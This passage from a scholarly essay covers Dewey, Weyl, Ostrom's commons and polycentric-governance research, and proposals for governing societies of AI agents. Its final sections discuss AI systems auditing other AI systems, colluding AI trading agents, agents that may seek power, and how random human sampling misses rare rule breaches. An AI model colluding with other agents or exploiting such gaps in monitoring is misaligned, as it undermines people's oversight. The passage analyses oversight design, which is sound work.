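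*Alignment as Jurisprudence* praises the results but warns that the process "involves a kind of rule by the majority". The warning is only partly right, because the researchers used Polis's score, which multiplies the levels of support in different opinion groups. Suppose one group has 700 members and another has 300. If 90 per cent of the large group and 30 per cent of the small one support a statement, it has 72 per cent support overall but scores 0.27. It therefore ranks below a statement with 60 per cent support in each group, which scores 0.36. This method protects a minority that votes as a group, but it does little for twenty wheelchair users scattered across both groups, who can be outvoted in each.

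Selecting for agreement has another drawback from Dewey's point of view. He wanted democracy to bring conflicts into the open, but this process left out most of the contested statements. In *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?* (2025), a panel transcript published by The UnPopulist, Clay Shirky of New York University described a similar choice in building AI for groups, between a tool that points out members' disagreements and one that produces language that hides them. A constitution made only of agreed principles gives a model no public guidance on the questions that divide people, so the company's other choices settle them.

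The study did lead to one revision to a widely used product. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it reported that it had added a principle from this research to Claude's constitution to encourage respect for disability rights. But participants did not get to try the finished model, find out where their principles had failed and write better ones. By Dorf and Sabel's standard, the process completed most of one cycle, in one place. A fuller version might have had hospitals, schools and trade unions each write a constitution, train a model on it, publish the results and learn from the others. It would also have needed an outside body that could require the company to take part, because Anthropic kept all of its discretion and did not have to report to anyone in return.

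This is a demanding standard for a first attempt. The team showed that the technical steps work, which was necessary before anyone could try the longer cycle.

### The Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project has since begun a larger and more regular exercise. Every other month, it puts questions about AI to a sample meant to represent the world's population, using software that also collects people's reasons. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* summarises seven rounds with more than 6,000 people from 70 countries. Repeating the survey goes some way towards meeting Dewey's demand for continuous inquiry.

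Some of the answers would be hard to guess. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that people trusted only family doctors and public research institutions more than their own chatbots. Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, writes that nearly one person in five finds a romantic relationship with an AI acceptable, and that more than one in ten would consider having one. The project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* found that nearly half wanted stricter rules for software agents that act for their users than for ordinary apps, and that most thought the builders should be mainly accountable for the agents. Some of these questions let people say, in Dewey's terms, where the shoe pinches.

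The dialogues are less well suited to comparing places. Seven rounds with 6,000 people average about 860 people a round, or about a dozen per country if each round covered all 70 countries equally. A round may be large enough to give a picture of world opinion, but a dozen people per country is far too few to tell whether Kenyans and Brazilians disagree. More importantly, Dorf and Sabel's cycle compares the results of different policies, and participants in the dialogues have not tried different policies. They give their opinions and describe their experience of much the same chatbots. This helps form hypotheses about what rules to have, but doesn't test them.

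Again, the organisers and their partners set the questions. For the eighth round, the project worked with the Windfall Trust, an organisation concerned with how to share the wealth that AI may create. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* lists several existing proposals, including a public wealth fund suggested by OpenAI and an "AI dividend" from the congressional candidate Alex Bores. The project argues that public deliberation ought to shape such policies. Participants could express a view about sharing the wealth, but those who thought a different question mattered more could only hope that it would be included in a later round.

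Nobody with the power to change the rules has to act on the answers, though some of these people do pay attention to the project. OpenAI worked with it on an earlier programme for democratic input and invited it to the OpenAI forum, where an OpenAI researcher led a discussion with the judges of a competition based on the dialogues. Saffron Huang, one of the project's founders, was also a researcher at Anthropic by 2025. These connections help the findings reach the people who build AI, but they also make it harder for the project to act as the independent centre in Dorf and Sabel's scheme, which has to be able to embarrass the bodies it compares.

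The project's accounts mostly describe revision as future work. Agnew calls the research on using these answers "early stage work". The most promising link between the answers and revision is Weval, a related project that lets anyone contribute to tests of how AI systems behave. Suppose that people in one round say a chatbot should never claim to have feelings. Volunteers could write a test for this, companies could publish their models' scores, and participants in a later round could say whether the change had made things better or whether they missed the old chatbot. The Global Dialogues already provide the most expensive part of this cycle, a regular way to reach thousands of people, but the cycle still lacks a company or government that has promised to respond.

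Better tools might not bring that about. On the panel, the journalist Mike Masnick said that Polis had existed for about a decade without spreading widely, and asked whether the people who control such tools might misuse them for their own ends. Shirky answered that this risk is permanent in any political system. Dorf and Sabel proposed making reporting a condition of public money and legal freedom, which requires a legislature willing to withhold them.

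### Weyl's laboratories

Weyl also calls for experiments, in response to the objection that plural institutions are too risky. A country that replaced its voting system with an untried formula might seriously harm itself, so he would start with cities, churches, companies, trade unions and Web 3 communities, and extend whatever works. He especially favors cities, because the world has roughly as many cities as a typical city has people. He also points to Taiwan, where digital democracy has had real consequences.

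This closely resembles Dorf and Sabel's democratic experimentalism in one respect, since many local bodies try different things, failures stay small and others can copy the successes. But Weyl approaches the trials as a mechanism designer. He lists as open questions which mechanisms are optimal in various models, how to set their parameters, and how to convey them to "their users". Such a designer starts with a goal, derives a rule that should achieve it if people behave as the model assumes, and then checks whether they do. The people in the trial provide data about the rule, whereas in Dewey's inquiry they can also decide that the rule was designed to solve the wrong problem.

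Suppose a city lets residents divide £1 million among ten projects by quadratic voting, and only 4 per cent take part. The designer might simplify the website or hand out more voting credits. The residents might say they did not vote because the council had drawn up all ten projects and none was the bus service they wanted. This complaint is a nuisance if the trial is only meant to test the voting formula, because it makes the data harder to interpret, but it may be the most useful thing the city learns if the trial is a shared inquiry.

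Weyl's essay leaves room for democratic experiments in Dewey's sense. He wants community organisers to help answer his questions, expects art and education to play a part, and hopes that concerns about legitimacy will keep shaping the designs. But he doesn't say in the essay that participants may reject the goal, and without that right they are only testing somebody else's mechanism. Such trials are worth running, as drug trials are, but holding them in a city doesn't mean that Dewey's arguments support them.

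Sabel and Simon contrast experimentalism with "minimalism", their name for an approach to public policy that borrows from markets and leaves officials as little discretion as possible. Quadratic funding looks more like minimalism, since people spend money and a formula sets the subsidy, while Weyl's wish to leave each group in charge of its own affairs looks more like experimentalism. A city could combine the two by letting neighbourhoods choose between the formula, a citizens' assembly and an ordinary council vote, and then comparing what each had built.

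### One method or many

Dewey and Weyl seem to disagree about science. Weyl puts "scientific method" in quotation marks and doubts that one universal method unites the academic fields. Dewey wanted "the method of intelligence and experimental control" to become the rule in social relations, as it already was in material production.

Weyl has a good case. Using one method for all of social life could easily favour whoever has the instruments. On the river, a chemist measures milligrams of nitrate and an economist measures pounds on the water bill. A congregation that baptises its members in the river knows something about its value that neither of them has measured. If the board accepts only evidence like the chemist's, it has taken a side before the inquiry begins, and the congregation will lose however carefully everyone observes the results.

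Dewey's best reply is that he meant something much less specific than the chemist's technique. *The Nature of Science*, a scholarly account of his view, describes it as forming hypotheses, testing them openly through action and communicating the findings widely. A congregation can do all of this. Its members can predict that the new embankment will drive people away from baptisms, and later report whether it did. Dewey also attacked modelling the study of people on physics, calling it another kind of dogma. Weyl needs some common test as much as Dewey does, because one city can learn nothing from another's trial unless they can agree on what would count as failure.

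This removes much, but not all, of the conflict. In 1935, Dewey asked readers to take the contrast between politics and the physical control of nature literally, and he expected that weighing claims publicly and scientifically would tend to reveal the public interest. Inquiry can show that the embankment halved attendance at baptisms and saved forty houses from flooding. People who agree on both facts may still disagree about whether it was worth building, as we would expect under Weyl's pluralism. Dewey's method for finding out what a policy did is therefore compatible with Weyl's position, but Dewey's confidence about how far the findings would bring people together is harder to reconcile with it.

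### Planning

Dewey's politics in the 1930s are a more awkward source for plural technology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Political Philosophy* lists *Liberalism and Social Action* among the works in which he expressed a liberal and democratic socialism. In that book Dewey called organized social planning "now the sole method of social action" by which liberals could achieve their aims, and wanted society to socialize the forces of production. He dismissed reforms that deal with one abuse at a time without an "inclusive plan". He highly valued small cooperative ventures as "experimental moves", but thought that society itself had to set up a cooperative industrial order. He also accepted that a majority that had begun a great social experiment might use force against a minority that resisted by force. On this reading, a hundred cities each trying out a different voting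 rule would be the kind of piecemeal reform he criticized.

Dewey can also be read as closer to the pluralists. He expected the change to be gradual and opposed those who would use violence to bring it about. He wanted to regiment "material and mechanical forces" so that individuals would be free to develop in their own ways. He criticized elections for adding up individuals while ignoring occupational groups and their knowledge, and thought that bodies representing producers and consumers could supplement the legislature. In 1927 he had been warier of organizing politics around work. By 1939 he distinguished a planned society, which takes its blueprint from above, from a continuously planning one. Continuous planning needs no single planner, and it would let people revise a plan as they would any other hypothesis.

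The text supports both readings well, because Dewey wanted both a comprehensive plan and an experimental attitude towards it, but the two are hard to combine. Thirty river boards can try thirty policies, and the worst can copy the best, but a country that puts all its industry under one plan has no second industry to compare it with and will find the plan very hard to reverse. Dorf and Sabel avoid this problem by keeping the experiments local and leaving out the socialized economy. Their version is easier to test than Dewey's but much less radical, and Dewey thought in 1935 that a liberalism that was not radical was "irrelevant and doomed".

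## What Ostrom found about polycentric governance

Thirty river boards that each try their own policy still have to deal with one another, because rivers join and fish swim between the boards' waters. Dorf and Sabel gave a national body the job of comparing the boards' results. In 1961 the political scientists Vincent Ostrom and Robert Warren and the economist Charles Tiebout asked whether independent public bodies could also work together without a higher authority to arrange it. Elinor Ostrom, then a graduate student and later Vincent's wife, worked with them on the idea and spent much of the next half century testing it.

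### Many centres in one city

In the 1950s, a large American city shared its metropolitan area with dozens of smaller cities, counties and special districts. Reformers thought there were too many governments to govern the area effectively, and wanted to merge them into one. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) called the proposed single government "Gargantua", a nickname they borrowed. They proposed calling the existing arrangement a polycentric political system, meaning one with "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other".

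Under this definition, the centres may compete, sign contracts, cooperate or take disputes to court, and they form a system to the extent that they do so in a consistent and predictable way. Whether they do is "an empirical question" in each case. In a decentralized system, a centre has delegated some of its authority and can presumably take it back, while a polycentric system has no such centre.

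The main example was Los Angeles County. After Lakewood became a city in 1954, the county expanded a scheme that let new cities buy services instead of setting up their own departments. The county sold policing in a standard unit, one patrol car on continuous duty with its supporting services. A city could also buy from a neighbour or a private firm, or do the work itself. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren used "provision" to mean deciding on a service and paying for it, and "production" to mean doing the work. Separating the two allows each to happen at its own scale, so a town of 5,000 people can decide how much policing it wants without owning a crime laboratory.

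The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi had already used the word "polycentric" in *The Logic of Liberty* (1951) for an order in which many independent participants adjust to one another under general rules rather than taking direction from a single authority. Vincent Ostrom (1991), in *The Meaning of American Federalism*, wrote that he learned of this only after the 1961 article had appeared. He disliked Polanyi's other name for such an order, "spontaneous", because he thought people had to create and maintain its rules deliberately. He remarked that anyone who has read James Madison's notes on the convention of 1787 knows that the American federation did not arise spontaneously. He also withdrew a suggestion in the 1961 article that the centres need "central mechanisms" to resolve their conflicts.

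The original concept was narrower than its later uses. A decade after the 1961 article, Vincent Ostrom explained in *Polycentricity* that the three had used "political" to mean "government", and that these governments' business was to supply public goods and services. A note to the original article rejects the word "pluralism" because it already referred to society in general. Weyl's essay offers "polycentrism" as an accurate alternative to "pluralism", and so merges two ideas that the three had deliberately kept apart.

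### Dewey's public in the 1961 article

Vincent Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren took their idea of a public from Dewey. They quote *The Public and Its Problems* for its definition of a public and on where to draw the line between private and public. The quotations document a link between two of the three sources of plural technology. That link comes from Vincent Ostrom's work on cities, before Elinor Ostrom began to publish on shared resources.

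They used Dewey's definition to work out how large a government should be. A playground affects a neighbourhood and national defence affects a whole nation, so the size of the public depends on the good. They distinguished this public from the political community, meaning the people decision-makers take into account, and from the formal organization, which has legal boundaries. By democratic standards, all three should coincide. They don't on the polluted river, because the public lives in Midford and Lowbridge but Upton's council takes only Upton into account.

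No country could have a separate government for every public good, and publics change as technology and habits do, so some mismatch between governments and publics is permanent. According to the article, governments can respond by redrawing their boundaries, cooperating voluntarily, or appealing to a higher level of government. Pasadena, for example, suffered severe smog that drifted in from a much larger area, and no city in southern California could control the smog. Responsibility for controlling it went first to county air pollution districts and then increasingly to the state.

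Dewey worried that modern society has too many publics. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren saw the variety of publics as a reason to have many governments of different sizes. Dewey might have answered that a government of the right size is little help to people who have not yet noticed what they have in common. The three shared some of this concern, and warned that poor communication inside a large organization could lead to "the eclipse of the public", the title of one of Dewey's chapters.

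The article also uses the phrase "relevant public", which Weyl and Tang use in their account of Dewey. It holds that the people decision-makers take into account should be the people the decision affects. This view is closer to Weyl and Tang's position than Dewey's own text is. The resemblance may be a coincidence, and taking people into account is still less than letting them decide.

### Large and small police departments

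The reformers argued for merging governments on the grounds that large departments give better service for the money. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested this claim on police departments in the 1970s, as she described in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009). They compared otherwise similar neighbourhoods served by departments of very different sizes. In Indianapolis, for example, they compared small suburbs that ran their own police with similar neighbourhoods nearby that the city force patrolled. They did further studies in Chicago and St. Louis, and other researchers repeated the work in Grand Rapids and Nashville. Across several indicators, Ostrom and her colleagues found no case in which a large centralized department outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods.

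A wider study covered 80 metropolitan areas. Two departments rarely supplied the same service to the same residents, although the reformers had expected many departments to mean much duplication. The most efficient departments in areas with many departments produced more from the same resources than the most efficient departments in areas with few. For radio communications and laboratory work, however, areas with few suppliers did better. One would expect this from the distinction between provision and production, since a patrol officer gains from knowing the streets, whereas a laboratory that serves twenty towns can keep expensive equipment busy. The evidence therefore favours a mixture of sizes over small government as such.

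The researchers could match neighbourhoods but could not assign people to them at random. Some residents may have moved to a suburb because they liked its police, which would make a small department look better than it was. Efficiency in this sense is output for a given input, so a department can be efficient while treating some residents unfairly. Even so, the studies are good evidence against the reformers' claim that mergers would reliably improve policing.

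### Common-pool resources

In the 1970s the Ostroms classified goods by how hard it is to keep people from using them and by how much one person's use leaves for others. Both are matters of degree, but combining the extremes gives four types of goods. A patrol that makes a street safer protects everyone on it, and one resident's safety takes little away from another's. But when one boat catches a fish, no other boat can catch it.

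| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves about as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to keep people out | Common-pool resource: fishery, groundwater basin, forest | Public good: national defence, weather forecast |
| Easy to keep people out | Private good: bread, clothing | Toll good: theatre, private club |

Users of a common-pool resource such as a fishery have a reason to take too much, since each keeps all of an extra catch while everyone shares the loss of breeding fish. Garrett Hardin and others concluded in the 1960s that the users could not solve this problem themselves and that a government or a private owner had to take charge.

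Elinor Ostrom's early research near Los Angeles made her doubt this. Water companies, city utilities and oil companies were pumping a coastal groundwater basin faster than it refilled, and seawater was seeping in. The pumpers met every month in a private association, confronted each other in court, and went to the legislature and then to local voters to set up a special district that would replenish the basin. Public authorities were involved at several points, but none took over the basin.

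For *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom drew on case studies, many of which her colleagues at Indiana University had collected in a database. The lasting institutions included Swiss mountain pastures, Japanese village commons, and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. The youngest was more than a century old. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let people send only as many cows to the high pasture as they could feed through the winter, which limited the herd and was easy to check. Ostrom hoped to find specific rules that made these institutions last, but they had no set of rules in common. So she looked for more general features that the lasting institutions shared and that the failed or fragile ones, such as some fisheries in Turkey and Sri Lanka, often lacked.

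### The eight principles on a New Mexico ditch

Ostrom called these features design principles. The acequias of the Taos Valley in New Mexico, irrigation ditches that their users run in common, show what each one means in practice. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, use them to illustrate several of the eight:

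1. Clear boundaries: everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends. Only people with water rights on a ditch may draw from it.
2. Rules that fit local conditions, with benefits in proportion to contributions. When water is plentiful, members receive it in proportion to their land and owe work on the ditch in the same proportion. When it is scarce, they change the rule so that everyone has enough to survive.
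3. A say in the rules: most people who have to follow the rules can take part in changing them. Members elect the ditch's officers and vote at its meetings.
4. Monitoring by people who answer to the users. Members irrigate one stretch of land before moving to the next, so anyone who takes water out of turn does so in front of the neighbours.
5. Graduated sanctions: penalties start small and rise with the seriousness or repetition of the offence. A member who misses the annual cleaning may owe a fine, and one who keeps refusing may lose water.
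6. Cheap and quick ways to settle conflicts. The ditch boss deals with quarrels between members, while communities take disputes with each other to outside courts. Some agreements that courts reached more than a hundred years ago are still the basis for sharing water.
7. A right to organize: outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules. New Mexico law recognizes acequias as local public bodies.
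8. Nested layers, where the resource is part of a larger system. Members manage their own ditch, and the ditches along a river agree on how to divide it.

To illustrate the drought rule, suppose 20 households farm 60 hectares, and their ditch normally carries 600 units of water, or 10 per hectare. In a drought it carries only 120. Dividing this by land would give a family with one hectare 2 units, when it needs 4 to keep its garden and animals alive. The members could instead give every household 4 units, which uses 80, and divide the other 40 by land. The family then gets about 4.7 units, and a farmer with 12 hectares gets 12 instead of 24. He has a reason to accept this rule, because he can't clean the ditch alone and needs his neighbours to stay.

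The eighth principle describes nested layers, like Simmel's concentric circles rather than his intersecting ones. Cox and colleagues propose extending it to links between neighbouring groups, which would cover more of what people usually mean by polycentric governance.

### Testing the principles on other cases

Ostrom had derived the principles from the cases she used to illustrate them, so they needed testing on other cases. Cox and colleagues collected 91 studies published since the book and scored each from 1 (strong opposition to the principles) to 5 (strong support). The average was 3.73. Most of the criticism was theoretical. Nine purely theoretical studies averaged 2.33, while detailed case studies averaged 3.85 and studies that combined several cases averaged 4.04.

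They also examined 77 individual cases, recording which principles were present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term. They split each of three principles in two and left out any case whose description was unclear on the point.

| Principle | Successes where it was present | Successes where it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries around the users | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
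| 1. Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2. Rules that fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| 2. Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. A say in the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| 4. Monitors present | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| 4. Monitors who are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
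| 6. Cheap ways to settle conflicts | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7. A right to organize | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. Nested layers | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

For each of the eight design principles, success was more common where the principle was present. The difference was very large for monitors who answer to the users and smallest for nested layers. There were so few cases that a link as strong as the one for nested layers would appear by chance about one time in fifteen even if nesting made no difference. Nesting is the principle closest to polycentric governance, so people who cite Ostrom's field evidence in favour of systems with many levels are relying on the principle with the weakest support.

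All three reviewers worked at Indiana University, and they found some of the studies in the library of the research workshop where Ostrom was based. To limit bias, they had two people score each study's overall support and kept the lower score when the two disagreed, but they did not apply this check to every individual case. The associations in the table may also run in either direction. In a study of 95 community forests in India, Arun Agrawal and Ashwini Chhatre found that forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards once a forest was already in trouble. Conversely, a community that manages its forest well may find it easier to pay for monitoring. Cox and colleagues recommend reading the principles as statements about what makes success more likely.

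### Communication and sanctions in the laboratory

Field cases differ in too many ways for researchers to isolate one cause, so Ostrom also ran laboratory experiments with the economists Roy Gardner and James Walker. In their standard design, eight people each divided tokens between a safe account, which paid 5 points a token, and a shared account that stood for a fishery. If the group put *X* tokens in the shared account, the account paid out 23*X* − *X*²/4 points, which the participants split in proportion to the tokens each had put in.

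The group earns the most when one more token would earn the same in either account. That happens when 23 − *X*/2 = 5, so *X* = 36, and the shared account then yields 324 points more than the safe one would have on the same tokens. But each person gains by putting more into the shared account, because most of the resulting loss falls on the other seven. If all eight are selfish and expect the others to be, each puts in 8 tokens, so *X* = 64 and the surplus falls to 128 points, about 40 per cent of the maximum.

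"Covenants with and without a Sword" (1992), by Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, reports that people who could not communicate overused the shared account, as standard game theory predicts. Groups whose members had 25 tokens each achieved only about 21 per cent of the maximum surplus, even less than the theory predicts for selfish players. When such groups could talk repeatedly, they reached about 73 per cent. The theory predicts no improvement from talking, because nobody could enforce a promise and each person still gained by breaking it.

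Sanctions worked poorly without conversation. Participants who could pay a fee to fine each other did so far more often than the theory predicts. The surplus rose to about 37 per cent of the maximum, but only 9 per cent remained after fees and fines. Groups that had talked and then chosen their own sanctions reached about 93 per cent, and 90 per cent after these costs. The more cooperative groups may have been more likely to adopt sanctions, which would exaggerate the benefit. The results nonetheless fit the field evidence that penalties work better when users have agreed on them.

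### Where the findings should hold

Most of this evidence comes from people who know who the other users are, can see roughly how much each one takes, expect to deal with them again, and are allowed to make their own rules. Without the first two conditions, nobody can tell who has broken an agreement. Repeated dealings give people a reason to keep agreements, because they will need their neighbours' cooperation later. Anyone who wants to apply Ostrom's findings to AI agents has to show that the agents meet these conditions or explain what would replace them.

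Two forests in the hills of Nepal show why the right to make rules matters. In Dhulikhel, the municipality banned people from taking anything from the forest, including the leaf litter and fallen twigs that custom had always allowed. It also paid the guards, so the villagers had no control over them. Compliance was poor and people took too much from the forest. In Jylachitti, the users hired two people to watch the forest, paid them with contributions from each household and supervised their work, with better results.

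The other conditions can be looser than they sound. In the Sahel, groups of herders have overlapping territories and negotiate access to shared areas as needed. A fixed list of users would suit them badly, but they still know whom they have to ask for access.

Success also depends on things outside the eight principles. Several of the studies that Cox and colleagues reviewed found that cooperation weakened when communities gained closer links to markets, possibly because people who can earn a living elsewhere depend less on the resource. Cox and colleagues think several principles could plausibly work at higher levels of government, but they reviewed only communities, so it is uncertain how far the findings apply to larger systems. People on different continents who share an atmosphere, for example, cannot watch each other use it the way villagers can watch each other irrigate from a shared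 ditch.

Ostrom warned against turning her findings into a universal remedy. In a 2007 article on going "beyond panaceas", she objected to recommending any one kind of solution, including community control, for every resource. She wanted researchers to diagnose each problem before recommending an arrangement, by working out which features of the resource, its users and their government affect people's incentives. In her 2009 lecture, she repeated that "one size fits all" policies are not effective. Imposing the eight principles on every village as a checklist would probably violate the second principle, which requires rules to fit local conditions.

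### Coordination and power

Keith Carlisle and Rebecca Gruby argue that having many decision-making centres is not enough to make a governance system work. For example, ten agencies can share responsibility for a coast and each leave the difficult decision to another. Carlisle and Gruby therefore distinguish the structure of a polycentric system from the conditions that help it function, such as shared rules, links between levels, accountability and ways of resolving conflict.

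Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren had described the same problem in 1961. A city that makes its factories reduce their smoke bears the whole cost, while its neighbours share the cleaner air and their factories gain an advantage over its own. Each city can then excuse its inaction by pointing to the others. The three authors never claimed that coordination was automatic, and they left it to research to find where it occurs.

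This answers Carlisle and Gruby's criticism but creates another difficulty. If a group of governments counts as a polycentric system only when its members adjust to each other, then polycentric systems coordinate by definition, and groups that fail to coordinate are excluded. The police researchers avoided this problem by counting the departments in each area and measuring their performance separately. Anyone making a claim about another polycentric system likewise needs to describe its structure in a way that does not depend on how well it performed.

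Tiffany Morrison and her co-authors (2019) raise a different objection in "The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance", which is that formally independent bodies can still have very unequal power. They distinguish power that comes from a system's formal design, power exercised in how people carry out its rules, and power to frame what others see as the problem, and all three can be unequal. Some of the critics in the review by Cox and colleagues found something similar inside communities, where influential residents or outside officials had taken over meetings meant to give everyone a say.

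The history of water in Los Angeles supports Morrison's objection. The city built the region's first major aqueduct on its own, and neighbouring areas that wanted the water had to join the city. Los Angeles could impose this condition without legal authority over them because it controlled the water. But their resistance eventually blocked further expansion on those terms. The cities then negotiated through the League of California Cities, which gave them neutral ground, and formed a joint district to bring water from the Colorado River.

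A defender of polycentric governance can point out that the neighbours had somewhere else to turn, and that a single government also has its favourites. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren expected Gargantua, their name for a single metropolitan government, to serve well-organized interests and neglect the rest. The reply is fair for cities, which have lawyers, voters and allies, but it offers less to a poor neighbourhood inside one. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren held that successful cooperation depends on whether the negotiators adequately represent the people concerned, and having many centres does not guarantee that. They also observed that local officials who wanted to keep higher levels of government out of their affairs tended to negotiate in secret, so residents might never learn what their city had given up.

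## Ostrom's ideas applied to societies of AI agents

Researchers now also apply Ostrom's studies of people to AI agents, which are programs built on language models. These agents can carry out tasks, exchange messages and start copies of themselves with little supervision. One company may run thousands of them, and agents from different companies share limited resources, such as a website's capacity to answer requests.

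### Institutional alignment

Most work on making AI safe focuses on one model at a time. In a common training method, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, compare this to a parent correcting a child and argue that it cannot scale to billions of agents. They forecast that machine intelligence will grow through societies of agents, and they propose "institutional alignment" as an alternative. Courts, markets and bureaucracies give people roles and norms to follow, they argue, so human societies do not depend on everyone being virtuous. Societies of agents would need digital equivalents of these institutions.

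The main component is a "role protocol", which sets out what the holder of a role has to do. In this scheme, an agent's identity matters less than whether it can fill its role. A courtroom works because judge, attorney and jury are well-defined positions, whoever fills them. Suppose a shop uses one agent to approve refunds. Its protocol might let it read the order, approve refunds up to £200, and pass anything larger to a second agent with a written reason. The shop could then replace the model behind either role without redesigning the process.

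Some AI systems would have the role of checking others. A labour department's AI might examine a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a judicial AI might assess whether an executive agency's risk scores meet constitutional standards. Governments would give these systems explicit values, such as due process, and private systems would check government ones in turn. Without such systems, Evans and colleagues think, a financial regulator would be sending business graduates with spreadsheets to catch colluding AI trading systems. They want people to stay involved, but their short essay does not specify which roles people would keep, who would write the protocols, or how anyone would discover that an auditing system had failed.

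### Ostrom, North and Madison

The essay cites Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* for the term "institutional alignment". The book supports the idea that good rules can lead self-interested people to cooperate, but it does not support treating members as interchangeable. On the New Mexico ditches, neighbours remember who took water out of turn, and members care who they elect as ditch boss. They also make their own rules, the part of Ostrom's work that the essay leaves out.

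The economist Douglass North, whom the essay cites in the next sentence, is a closer source for the idea of roles. In *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance* (1990), he called institutions the rules of the game and distinguished them from the players. He thought cooperation was hard to sustain when people did not deal with each other repeatedly, knew little about each other, or were part of a very large group, so complex economies needed courts and other third parties to enforce agreements between strangers. Billions of agents that can appear and vanish in a moment resemble these strangers much more than the neighbours Ostrom described.

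For AI systems that audit each other, the closest source is James Madison. The essay cites the 51st *Federalist* paper (1788), which most historians credit to him, for the principle that power must check power. But Madison did not think separate offices were enough. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote, so an officeholder's own interests had to be tied to the rights of the office. An auditing agent has no career to protect. Madison also wanted each branch to have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, whereas a labour department might buy its auditing agent from the company whose hiring software the agent checks.

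Some of Ostrom's other work fits the proposal better. Her *Understanding Institutional Diversity* (2005) treats positions as something that rules create and participants fill. She and Sue Crawford had also published a "grammar" that divides a rule into five parts: whom it covers; whether they must, may or must not act; what the action is; when the rule applies; and what happens if they break it. The rule "Booking agents must not send more than 200 requests a minute at busy times, or they lose access for an hour" contains all five.

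A rival proposal, *Institutional AI* (2026), draws on this grammar, according to *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (2026). It would put the rules in a public "governance graph" outside the agents. The graph lists the states an agent can be in, such as good standing or suspension, and the events that move it from one to another. A separate program monitors the agents, applies the penalties and logs every change. The graph is more exact than a role protocol, and people can inspect it. But the designers write the rules, so the proposal uses Ostrom's way of describing rules without applying her finding that rules tend to last longer when the users help make them.

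### Polycentric governance of AI

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) use Ostrom's work on polycentric governance in *Societal and technological progress*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in a personal capacity. They reject the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would agree on one ethics. They prefer the philosopher Richard Rorty's image of moral progress as sewing a large patchwork quilt, and they want AI researchers to study how people who disagree can live together.

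Leibo and colleagues propose that AI systems receive more information about their setting and keep learning from feedback, and that communities be able to adjust the systems they use. They also propose spreading decisions about appropriate behaviour over "multiple, overlapping centers of authority", including users, app developers, platforms and regulators. A technical support assistant and a comedy-writing assistant could then run on the same model with different norms, while the model's supplier kept some basic safety limits. Leibo and colleagues expect some agents, human or artificial, to seek power, and want institutions that stop any agent from dominating the rest.

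This use of Ostrom is more substantial than the single citation for institutional alignment. But the centres in a polycentric system must be formally independent, and not all of these are. A regulator is independent of a platform, but a user controls her assistant through settings that the platform can remove. The relation between user and platform is therefore decentralized rather than polycentric under the definition that Vincent Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren gave in 1961. A community that ran its own copy of a model on its own computers would come closer to being an independent centre.

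Ostrom's work is also weaker evidence than Leibo and colleagues suggest for the claim that institutions can hold people together despite profound moral disagreement. In *Governing the Commons*, she noted that the users in her long-lasting cases did not differ greatly in wealth, skills, ethnicity or other ways that might divide them. Farmers who quarrel over water still share an interest in keeping the irrigation ditch running. People who disagree about whether a chatbot should be allowed to mock a religion may have no comparable shared interest.

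In *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’* (2026), Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça also call for polycentric governance, but never name Ostrom. They argue that an AI agent both acts within institutions and serves as one, because its code sets the terms on which people deal with, say, a benefits office. They worry about the kind of arrangement that Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas propose, because if only software can control software, each new layer of control leaves people with less to decide. Almeida and colleagues therefore want people to lead the audits, and to set and record every agent's objectives so that responsibility remains traceable. They also want local trials with public participation, and point to Australia's GovAI platform, where public servants test AI tools in controlled settings.

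They describe existing AI governance as already polycentric, but also as a weak regime with no defined centre, which is a useful warning that adding centres is not enough. But they emphasize that centres in polycentric governance operate independently, and say little about how the centres adjust to each other. Under the original concept, regulators that ignored one another would not form a polycentric system.

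Almeida and colleagues are closer to Ostrom on monitoring than Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas are, because they want the monitors to answer to the people affected. They acknowledge that speed is a difficulty. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and a human auditor reads 50 of them at random. If one decision in a hundred breaks a rule, the auditor has about a 40 per cent chance of finding a breach on the first day and a 92 per cent chance within five days. If the agent breaks a rule only once a day, the daily chance of finding it is 0.5 per cent. People can find frequent breaches this way, but they need software to find rare, disastrous ones. Almeida and colleagues accept automated tools that improve accountability, so much of the disagreement is about who decides what the tools look for and what happens when they find it.

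### GovSim

Experiments can test whether agents behave at all like Ostrom's users. The best-known test is GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which Piatti, Jin and colleagues built for language models and described in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In its fishery, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Every month, each agent privately chooses its catch, the program reveals all the catches, and the agents discuss them in ordinary language. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit.

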